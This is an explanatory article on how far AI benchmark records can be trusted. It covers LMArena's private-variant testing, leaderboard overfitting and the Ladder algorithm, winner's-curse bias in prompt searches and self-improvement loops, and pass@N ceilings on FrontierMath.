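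*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena side, criticises the simulation for counting two effects together as inflation. One is that versions of a model can have different true scores, and finding the best one is, on the note's account, part of a benchmark's job. The other is luck from a limited number of votes, which the note considers the only bias and which fades as votes accumulate. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, this luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

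The two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds to the best score. For 50 identical copies and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points using the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which is too high at this size. The exact expected best gives 14.3. Both figures are far below 50 or 100 points, and the two sides disagree over whether a developer deserves credit for the remaining points.

Arena's position is right for someone choosing a model, because a version that is truly better is worth having however many others the developer tried. But the number of versions matters when reading the record curve, because a developer that goes from 3 private versions to 27 can release a better model without improving its methods.

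### Do voters pick the better model?

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Arena's operators also argued in their defence that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble a model's eventual users. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, because Arena attracts many developers and limits the length of prompts.

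The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and an OpenAI model judged the answers.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
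| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, did not improve. LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the 112% gain doesn't show that human voters would respond in the same way. Still, the experiment shows that versions can differ greatly in how well they suit Arena's kind of prompt without differing much in general knowledge. A developer that picks the best of 27 versions by Arena votes is selecting partly for that suitability, so the gain would persist however many new votes Arena collected, but it might be much smaller on a different test.

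### What the 2026 rules change

Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. They can also withdraw a version before it has collected enough votes. If a developer releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes cast after release.

Fresh votes act as a retest. Hays and colleagues note that if Arena leaves the private votes out of the public rating, developers gain nothing from luck in private testing. If Arena keeps them, the gain shrinks in proportion to the private votes' share of all votes. A version rated 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes, and about 2 points too high after 9,000.

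The policy does not specify how many fresh votes are enough, or whether the private votes still count after that. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The 2026 rule covers every model that a provider tests privately and then releases.

For a well-known model, the difference soon becomes small. An example table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of its open-source rating software, gives the experimental Llama 4 entry a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. By the standard error formula, that corresponds to about 7,500 votes. If 1,000 of those came from a private test that had overrated the model by 22 points, only about 3 points of the overrating would remain.

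Another rule addresses the Llama 4 swap. A developer can get a score for a model shortly before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that the released model differs, it removes the entry until it can test the public version. Arena also requires access to the model for at least 30 days.

These rules deal with most of the luck and with swapped models, but not with the gain from variant spread. They also don't require developers to disclose how many versions they tested or what the unpublished versions scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Such a limit would reduce the gain from variant spread by more than half, since the expected best of 3 is 0.85 standard deviations above the average and the expected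 best of 27 is 2.0. It would also stop developers from finding some better models. Publishing the number of versions and their scores would let outsiders estimate how much the search contributed without restricting it.

### Copies that are all public

Fresh votes also don't prevent a developer from releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Each copy gets its own public votes, so chance affects each score separately. Hays and colleagues proved that under Arena's rating method, a developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning benefits from entering another copy, provided there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

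One estimate of the effect comes from simulations based on Arena's leaderboards on 1 January 2026. The simulations treated the published ratings as the true scores, generated new votes, and added between one and five copies of each model. One extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

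One proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If a model gets a higher rating than one its developer ranked above it, the system lowers its rating to match that model's. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 2 gets lucky and scores 1069 while copy 1 scores 1052, both end up at 1052. The developer has to rank the copies before seeing the votes, so a second copy gives it no advantage on average.

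A developer that ranks its models wrongly could push a good model down. Hays and colleagues suggest enforcing the developer's ranking only where the confidence intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from voters can override it. They also suggest letting developers use private tests to work out the ranking, as long as Arena then collects fresh votes for the public rating. A developer could still test 27 versions in private and release only the strongest, without outsiders knowing how many it had tested.

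## Do scores stay trustworthy when systems are tuned repeatedly on the same test?

A developer who tests 27 private versions on Arena and releases the best one uses the scores only to pick a version. Most developers also use scores to decide what to try next. They run an agent on a benchmark, change the prompt based on the result, and run it again on the same tasks. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test. It can cause overfitting, where the observed score rises but the true score does not. In theory, adaptive reuse causes overfitting much faster than independent attempts do.

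### Why learning from the score can be so much worse

With *N* independent attempts, luck adds at most about √(2 ln *N*) standard errors to the best score. To get a similar limit for adaptive attempts, Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, count every system that the developer might end up building. A test with *n* tasks can return *n* + 1 different scores, and each score may lead to a different next system. After *k* rounds there are up to (*n* + 1)^*k* possible systems. Putting that number in place of *N* gives a limit of roughly

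$$\sqrt{2 \ln (n+1)^k} = \sqrt{2k \ln(n+1)}$$

standard errors. For 100 attempts on 500 tasks, the limit rises from about 3 standard errors to about 35, which is most of the scale from 0% to 100%. The guarantee is then practically worthless.

That is a worst case, but a simple attack comes surprisingly close to it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe it for a test with hidden yes-or-no answers:

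1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score 50% or more.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave, and submit the result.

A random sheet that scores 51% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines many such small advantages. The table shows the expected scores on 4,000 questions, calculated with the normal approximation. Every sheet's true score is 50%.

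| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

An attack can inflate the public score even if only its final submission depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt simulated such an attack in a contest with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 questions but stayed at about 50%, the chance level, on the other 8,000.

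### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits how much a leaderboard reveals. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a system, and the software scores it on the hidden test.
3. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. This becomes the new best.
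4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old best again.

Suppose a leaderboard updates a participant's score only when a submission beats their previous best by at least one point, and rounds the new score to a whole point. If their best score is 78%, a submission that scores 78.6% changes nothing, and the participant learns only that it fell short of the margin. A submission that scores 79.3% appears as 79%. The score can rise at most about 100 times, however many systems the participant submits. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing, and the feedback can lead to only a small number of different systems.

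Blum and Hardt prove that after *k* submissions to a test with *n* tasks, the Ladder's error is at most roughly (ln *k*/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's guarantee is useful only when the test is large. With 1,000 submissions and 500 tasks, its bound is 0.24, or 24 percentage points, before constant factors.

A second version of the algorithm needs no preset margin. It requires the new system to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between their scores, which depends on how many tasks they disagree on. If two agents get different results on 40 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, that standard error is about 1.3 points, so the new agent would have to solve at least seven more tasks than the old one. The median record in 2025 beat the previous one by four tasks. Blum and Hardt describe their use of this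 test as mainly heuristic, because its assumptions fail once participants adapt to the data.

In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than the gain expected by chance from picking the best of *k* random answer sheets. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there, not that it helps.

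The Ladder has weaknesses too. A participant with many accounts gets separate feedback on each one, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that allows severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder also can't protect a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, because developers can run the public tasks themselves and see every score.

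### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle contests score every entry on two parts of a test set, one public and one private. Participants see their public scores during the contest. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end and uses them to decide the winner. If participants overfit the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among contests scored by accuracy, the most popular received 35,247 submissions, and its public scores were based on 249,344 items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, the majority-vote attack would gain about 8 points with that many submissions. The actual public and private scores were almost identical.

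Most of the other contests looked similar. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points and about as often negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had either a very small test (one had only 90 public items) or a test that the organisers had not split at random.

The evidence is less reassuring for the best entries, which are the ones that set records. Among the top 10% of submissions to a contest on insurance purchases, public scores were about one point too high. Roelofs and colleagues also found more large gaps than chance would produce in most of the contests they examined closely, and the pattern was strongest in the top 10%. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small. To protect against it, they suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test items, 20 times the size of SWE-bench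 Verified.

Even a small gain from tuning on the test can decide a close contest. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). A plot of its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

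The newer *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Part of its evidence comes from contests picked because they had the largest gaps between public and private scores. These contests show that overfitting can be serious, but not how often it is.

### New tests for old image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. In CIFAR-10, models sort small pictures into 10 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawn from the same sources as the originals and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new images than on the original test sets.

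| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most time to adapt to the old test.

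Those slopes make the progress look better than it was. Models had nearly solved the original CIFAR-10 test, which left little room for further gains. The best network made about nine times fewer errors than the older method on the original test but only six times fewer on the new one. Still, the newer models were much better on both tests.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image belonged to its class. On a new test made of the images that the most workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. On one that matched the original images' acceptance rates, it was 11.8 points lower. Seemingly minor choices about which images to include therefore moved scores by about 14 points, far more than a decade of reuse seems to have done.

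The study can't rule out that overfitting raised every model's old score by about the same amount. That would make each record too high without changing the slope of the record curve much.

### Why the damage stayed small

One reason scores can stay trustworthy is that models make similar mistakes, so chance in the choice of test images tends to raise or lower their scores together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent.

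Similarity between models has a modest measured benefit if the models are fixed in advance. Under standard theory, about 257,000 such models can be scored on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Mania and colleagues show that similarity raises this number about fourfold, and more under stronger assumptions. They also prove a better limit for adaptive attempts, but it applies only when the systems a developer might build are similar enough.

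Having many classes also helps limit overfitting. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, whereas a wrong guess among 1,000 classes rules out only one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, and it started from a good classifier's predictions. A multiple-choice test with four options has much less of this protection.

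Researchers may also follow the Ladder algorithm without knowing it. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who checks only whether a new system is well above the previous best is effectively running it. Hardt and Recht add that publishing habits encourage this, since a result usually needs to beat the state of the art. This keeps a field's scores trustworthy only while researchers ignore small improvements, which they did not do on SWE-bench Verified.

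### What changes with language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and contest entries tested on thousands of items, whereas benchmarks for language models often have only a few hundred. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, is an extreme case. By 2024 its organisers had acknowledged that about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which reviews evaluation methods. The number of scores alone doesn't show how much overfitting occurred. Random guessing would gain little on these puzzles because each answer is a whole grid of colours, but developers could still keep changes that happened to suit those 100 tasks.

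Language models are also easy to tune repeatedly, because a program can write new prompts, score them on benchmark items and do this hundreds of times without retraining the model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to report the score of the best-scoring prompt from such a search. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One search method tried prompts at random and the other used DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts automatically. Each ran with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens.

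The SIREN method starts after the search has finished and uses questions that were not used in the search. It keeps the shortlist of prompts fixed and randomly splits the questions into two halves. It uses the scores on one half to set a weight for each prompt, then uses those weights to average the scores on the other half. It repeats this ten times with new splits and averages the results.

The table compares three ways of reporting, in percentage points above or below a common reference score. Each row averages 44 combinations of model and budget.

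| Questions and search method | Highest score on all questions | Pick on one half, score on the other, ten times | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the one-to-three-point gap in the first column probably comes from how the reference score is calculated, not from luck in picking the winner (the winner's curse). The reference score uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. SIREN therefore reports roughly the average score of the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt should beat that average even on new questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can reflect the choice of reporting rule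 as well as estimation error.

The middle column gives a better idea of how much luck raised the winning scores, because each winner is scored there on questions that weren't used to choose it. Those scores are 0.7 to 0.9 points below the first column in every row. Choosing on half the questions also finds a slightly worse prompt on average, so luck probably accounts for no more than that gap.

This changes the practical advice for some models. With a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the DSPy search found a mathematics prompt for Yi-1.5 that scored 21.4%, compared with 19.6% for the default prompt. The repeated halves give 21.1%, so the winning prompt would probably have gained more than a percentage point over the default, even though the reference score of 19.3% makes the tuning look useless.

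### Loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions

Some systems repeat this choice many times and build each change on the last. In the simplest loop, a model proposes several rewrites of its own instructions, tests them on a small set of items, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Then it starts again from there, usually with the same items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how far the measured gain of the best-looking rewrite exceeds its true gain. For *K* rewrites,

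$$\text{average overstatement} = e_K \, \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{v^2 + s^2}} + \bar{c}$$

The first term is the formula for luck among private versions on Arena, with *K* rewrites in place of *N* versions. Here *v* is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each rewrite. The other term, *c̄*, is the average error the rewrites share because the loop compares them all with the same current version on the same items. If the items are new each time, *c̄* is zero.

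For example, if the true effects of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise is 10 points, the best-scoring rewrite would appear 11.5 points better than the average one. Its advantage on new items would be only 2.3 points, because the other 9.2 points came from luck.

A loop also overrates changes because it accepts only those that appear to help. Suppose that a single rewrite lowers the true score by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. The loop accepts it only if luck more than makes up for the loss, which happens 16% of the time. Given that it does, the average error is

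$$\frac{\phi(1)}{1 - \Phi(1)} \approx 1.53$$

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below a given value. With noise of 5 points, a rewrite that costs 5 points would enter the loop with an average reported gain of 2.6 points. The same reasoning gives an overstatement of 0.8 standard deviations for a rewrite with no effect and 2.4 for one that does twice as much harm, though the loop would accept the latter only 2% of the time.

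Harmful rewrites are common. Hu and Tang ran loops that rewrote instructions with small Qwen models, four rewrites per round, and scored every rewrite on 600 items that the loops never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped a lot, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting.

A preregistered follow-up study, with hypotheses and design fixed in advance, used three kinds of task: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). With 16 selection items, the loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

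### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If many accepted changes are harmful, a stricter acceptance rule should help. Hu and Tang compared several rules with the greedy one, which accepts any change that improves the measured score. The table shows each rule's final accuracy on unseen items, with standard errors where available.

| Rule | When the loop accepts the best-looking rewrite | Result compared with greedy |
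|---|---|---|
| Significance test (McNemar) | Its gain is statistically significant at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points worse on TREC, for a small and a larger model |
| Select, then confirm | It wins on one half of the items and also beats the current version on the other | 1.6 ± 1.2 points worse with 16 items |
| Bayes gate | Its expected true gain, estimated with the help of pilot runs, is positive | 2.1 ± 1.1 points worse with 16 items |

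No rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, although the last two differences are small enough to be chance. The significance test probably failed because it rejected good changes along with bad ones. With 16 items, a rewrite can pass the test only by solving at least five more items than the current version, a gain of 31 points. The large improvement from the first rewrite would often fall short of that.

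Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which is that a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score that later rewrites have to beat on the same items. This makes rewrites harder to accept, much as the Ladder's margin does, but it also makes it harder for better versions to replace a lucky one. Their experiments are consistent with this effect but don't isolate it.

More items reduced the overstatement more reliably than any rule. The next table shows results for searches that started from instructions that were already good. GEPA is a published optimiser that has a model study its failures and rewrite a program's instructions. Each pair of numbers gives the reported gain, then the gain on unseen items, in points.

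| Search | Task | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting loop | TREC | 12.5 / −2.2 | 5.4 / 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting loop | Banking77 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |

These results rest on only four or five runs per cell. They resemble a team chasing a record more closely than a search from a one-sentence instruction does, because such a team usually starts with a strong system. When GEPA started from a simple program with 16 items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, of which about half (19.2) was real. When it started from a strong system, few real improvements were left to find, and almost all of the gain it reported was luck.

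A small audit can correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses, and removed the average bias. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points. Confirming a gain that small would take a few hundred items.

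It is uncertain how far these figures apply to records set by coding agents. Hu and Tang tuned only instructions, used models with at most 27 billion parameters to propose changes, and did not test agents or programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so if the same pattern holds there, a single tuning loop would inflate the measured gain by a few points at most. Hu and Tang also cite a 2026 audit of agent set-ups improved by automatic search. With equal budgets, these set-ups did not consistently beat simply spending more computation on each task.

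## What does it show when a model solves a problem once in many tries?

When a system tries every problem on a benchmark *N* times, its pass@*N* (the share of problems solved at least once) can be much higher than its single-run score. A user who can't check the answers needs a third score, the share of problems the system gets right when it makes *N* tries and then chooses one answer itself.

Suppose a system solves a maths problem in 10% of its tries. In 32 tries it has a 97% chance of finding the right answer at least once, so the problem will almost certainly count as solved under pass@32. But the right answer will typically appear only about three times. If the system submits its most common answer, it succeeds only when no wrong answer appears more often. If it picks an answer at random, its chance of being right is 10%. If it can reliably check its answers, its chance is 97%.

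Pass@*N* means little on questions whose answers a system can guess. Random guessing would solve 97% of yes-or-no questions at least once in five tries. The measure is more informative when the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, because lucky guesses are very rare.

### Why pass@N can grow with the logarithm of N

Suppose a benchmark has *M* problems, and the system solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ* in any one try. If the tries are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*. Averaging the chance of at least one success over the problems gives

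$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

For a hard problem, the chance of at least one success at first grows in proportion to the number of tries, *N*. It levels off near certainty once *N* is several times 1/*pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the chance of success on a single try. As *N* grows, gains in the score therefore come first from easy problems and later from very hard ones.

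The table shows an invented benchmark of 100 problems in five groups of 20. The last group has no column because the system can never solve those problems.

| Tries | Solved, *p* = 1/2 | Solved, *p* = 1/20 | Solved, *p* = 1/200 | Solved, *p* = 1/2,000 | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 29.1 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 48.7 |
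| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 79.9 |

Up to 1,000 tries, each tenfold increase in *N* adds 18 to 20 problems because it brings another group within reach, so the total grows roughly in proportion to log *N*. The next tenfold increase adds only 12, and further tries add almost none.

The pattern holds only if each tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. If a benchmark has few problems that are very hard but still solvable, the curve flattens early.

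### Repeated tries on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined how many FrontierMath problems the models of October 2025 could solve with repeated tries. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished maths problems, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The study used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3.

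There was some evidence that pass@*N* grows in proportion to log *N* when language models repeat a benchmark. If that held without limit, enough tries would solve all of FrontierMath. To test this, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can also search the web, 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers.

| Tries | GPT-5, pass@*N* | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent, pass@*N* | Gain from doubling, in points |
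|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Under logarithmic growth, every doubling would add the same amount. Here the gains shrank each time, and GPT-5's last doubling added only 1.5 points.

The first two rows also show that the models could usually solve a problem again once they had solved it in a single run. GPT-5 solved 85 problems in one run and 101 in two, so it must have solved about 69 problems both times (85 + 85 − 101). If it solved a problem in one run, it therefore had about an 81% chance of solving it in the next. For ChatGPT Agent, the figure is about 76%.

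The best of GPT-5's 32 runs would score about 32%, while its pass@32 is 46% because pass@32 takes the best result on each problem separately. The 32% estimate comes from the same counts, which imply that GPT-5's total varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about four problems, or 1.4 points.

Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its FrontierMath runs, from GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and a range of other models. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same ones. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems had solutions from at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system with web search.

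### How Epoch AI arrived at a ceiling of 70%

The ceiling is an estimate of what the models of October 2025 could solve together with unlimited tries. For GPT-5, each doubling of tries had added about one point less than the one before, so Epoch AI expected one more gain of about half a point and then nothing. By the same reasoning, it expected ChatGPT Agent to gain about 6 more points. Assuming the two models would not solve any of the same new problems, these gains raised the total from 57% to 64%. Epoch AI allowed 6 more points for all the other models and reached 70%.

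As a check, GPT-5 was given another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 tries failed. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems needed only more tries, but ten problems are a small sample. If GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 unsolved problems, a random ten would still have included none of them about 6% of the time.

The test also can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 tries and would need about 709 tries for an even chance of solving it at least once. GPT-5 had 132 tries at each of the ten problems, and with that many tries the model in the example would have an 88% chance of never solving its problem.

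The estimate is weaker where it assumes that each gain is a fixed number of points smaller than the last. ChatGPT Agent's gains fit another pattern just as well, in which each is about 83% of the one before. Under that pattern, unlimited tries would add about 20 more points instead of 6, and ChatGPT Agent could reach 69% on its own. Epoch AI acknowledges that the curves might keep growing very slowly without limit.

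The estimate still helps interpret later records. If a new model's gains come from problems that older models had sometimes solved, the new model is more reliable. Gains on problems that no model had solved are better evidence of new ability. If the ceiling was right, a single run that beat it would have to include such gains.

### The records of 2026

Single-run scores rose quickly over the following months. The first two rows of the table below are from 2025. The result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The next two results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the GPT-5.5 Pro scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

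| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 29% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Original | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 88% |

On the original version, all of these scores for Tiers 1–3 were below the 70% ceiling, and none passed the 57% that older models had already solved between them. Judging by the totals alone, GPT-5.5 Pro may not have solved any problem on Tiers 1–3 that no AI had solved before. It was still a much better model to use, because it solved about as many problems in one run as ChatGPT Agent had in 16.

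Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, scored 87%, far above the ceiling, but on a different version of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on the day of the release that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of the models stayed similar.

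The correction alone made a large difference. GPT-5.5 had scored 35% on the original Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI then removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, or about 31 of 41, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 removed or corrected problems before and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen only to 29 of 41, or 71%. The two additional solved problems could be due to chance or to differences between OpenAI's test set-up and Epoch AI's.

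The errors also undermine the estimated ceiling. In October 2025, Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. The review found more than four times as many errors as Epoch AI had allowed for. Depending on how many of the ten public problems needed correcting, 162 to 172 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 56% to 59%, were sound from the start. The models of October 2025 had already solved 57% of the set.

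The match may be a coincidence. Some faulty problems were probably solvable anyway, since a model can reach the expected answer despite a vague question. But a model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong answer key gets no credit, however many tries it has. So the 70% ceiling may have reflected faults in the benchmark as much as the limits of the models. Claude Fable 5's score doesn't show how far it surpassed what the older models could do with unlimited tries. A fair test would give those models many tries at the corrected problems.

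Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 projected a single-run score of 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 beat that on the corrected version less than three weeks before the period ended, but no listed score on the original version came close to 70%.

### How many solutions were new?

Epoch AI counted how many problems in the original Tier 4 each new record run solved for the first time. *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro.

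| Model | Solved in the record run (of 48) | Of these, never solved before | Solved by any model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 9 problems to 15, solving four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro then raised it to 18, with one more new solution. About half of the total rise therefore came from new solutions, and the rest from more reliably solving problems that models had solved before.

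Some of the new solutions involved shortcuts. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, to skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other Tier 4 problems, judged the models' solutions to them valid but said they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so these solutions earn the same credit as the intended ones.

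More tries can also make up for a weaker model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 27% on Tier 4 in a single run. Epoch AI ran it ten more times and got a pass@10 of 38%, equal to the single-run score of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. One of the ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. A record list that mixed pass@10 with single-run scores would rank the two models equally, but a user of GPT-5.4 would have to work out which of its ten answers to trust.

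GPT-5 Pro's two runs show the same thing on a small scale. Each run solved six problems, but only four were solved in both, so together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%.

OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores, but there is no sign of this in the results. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI has not shared.

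### Proofs that a computer has checked

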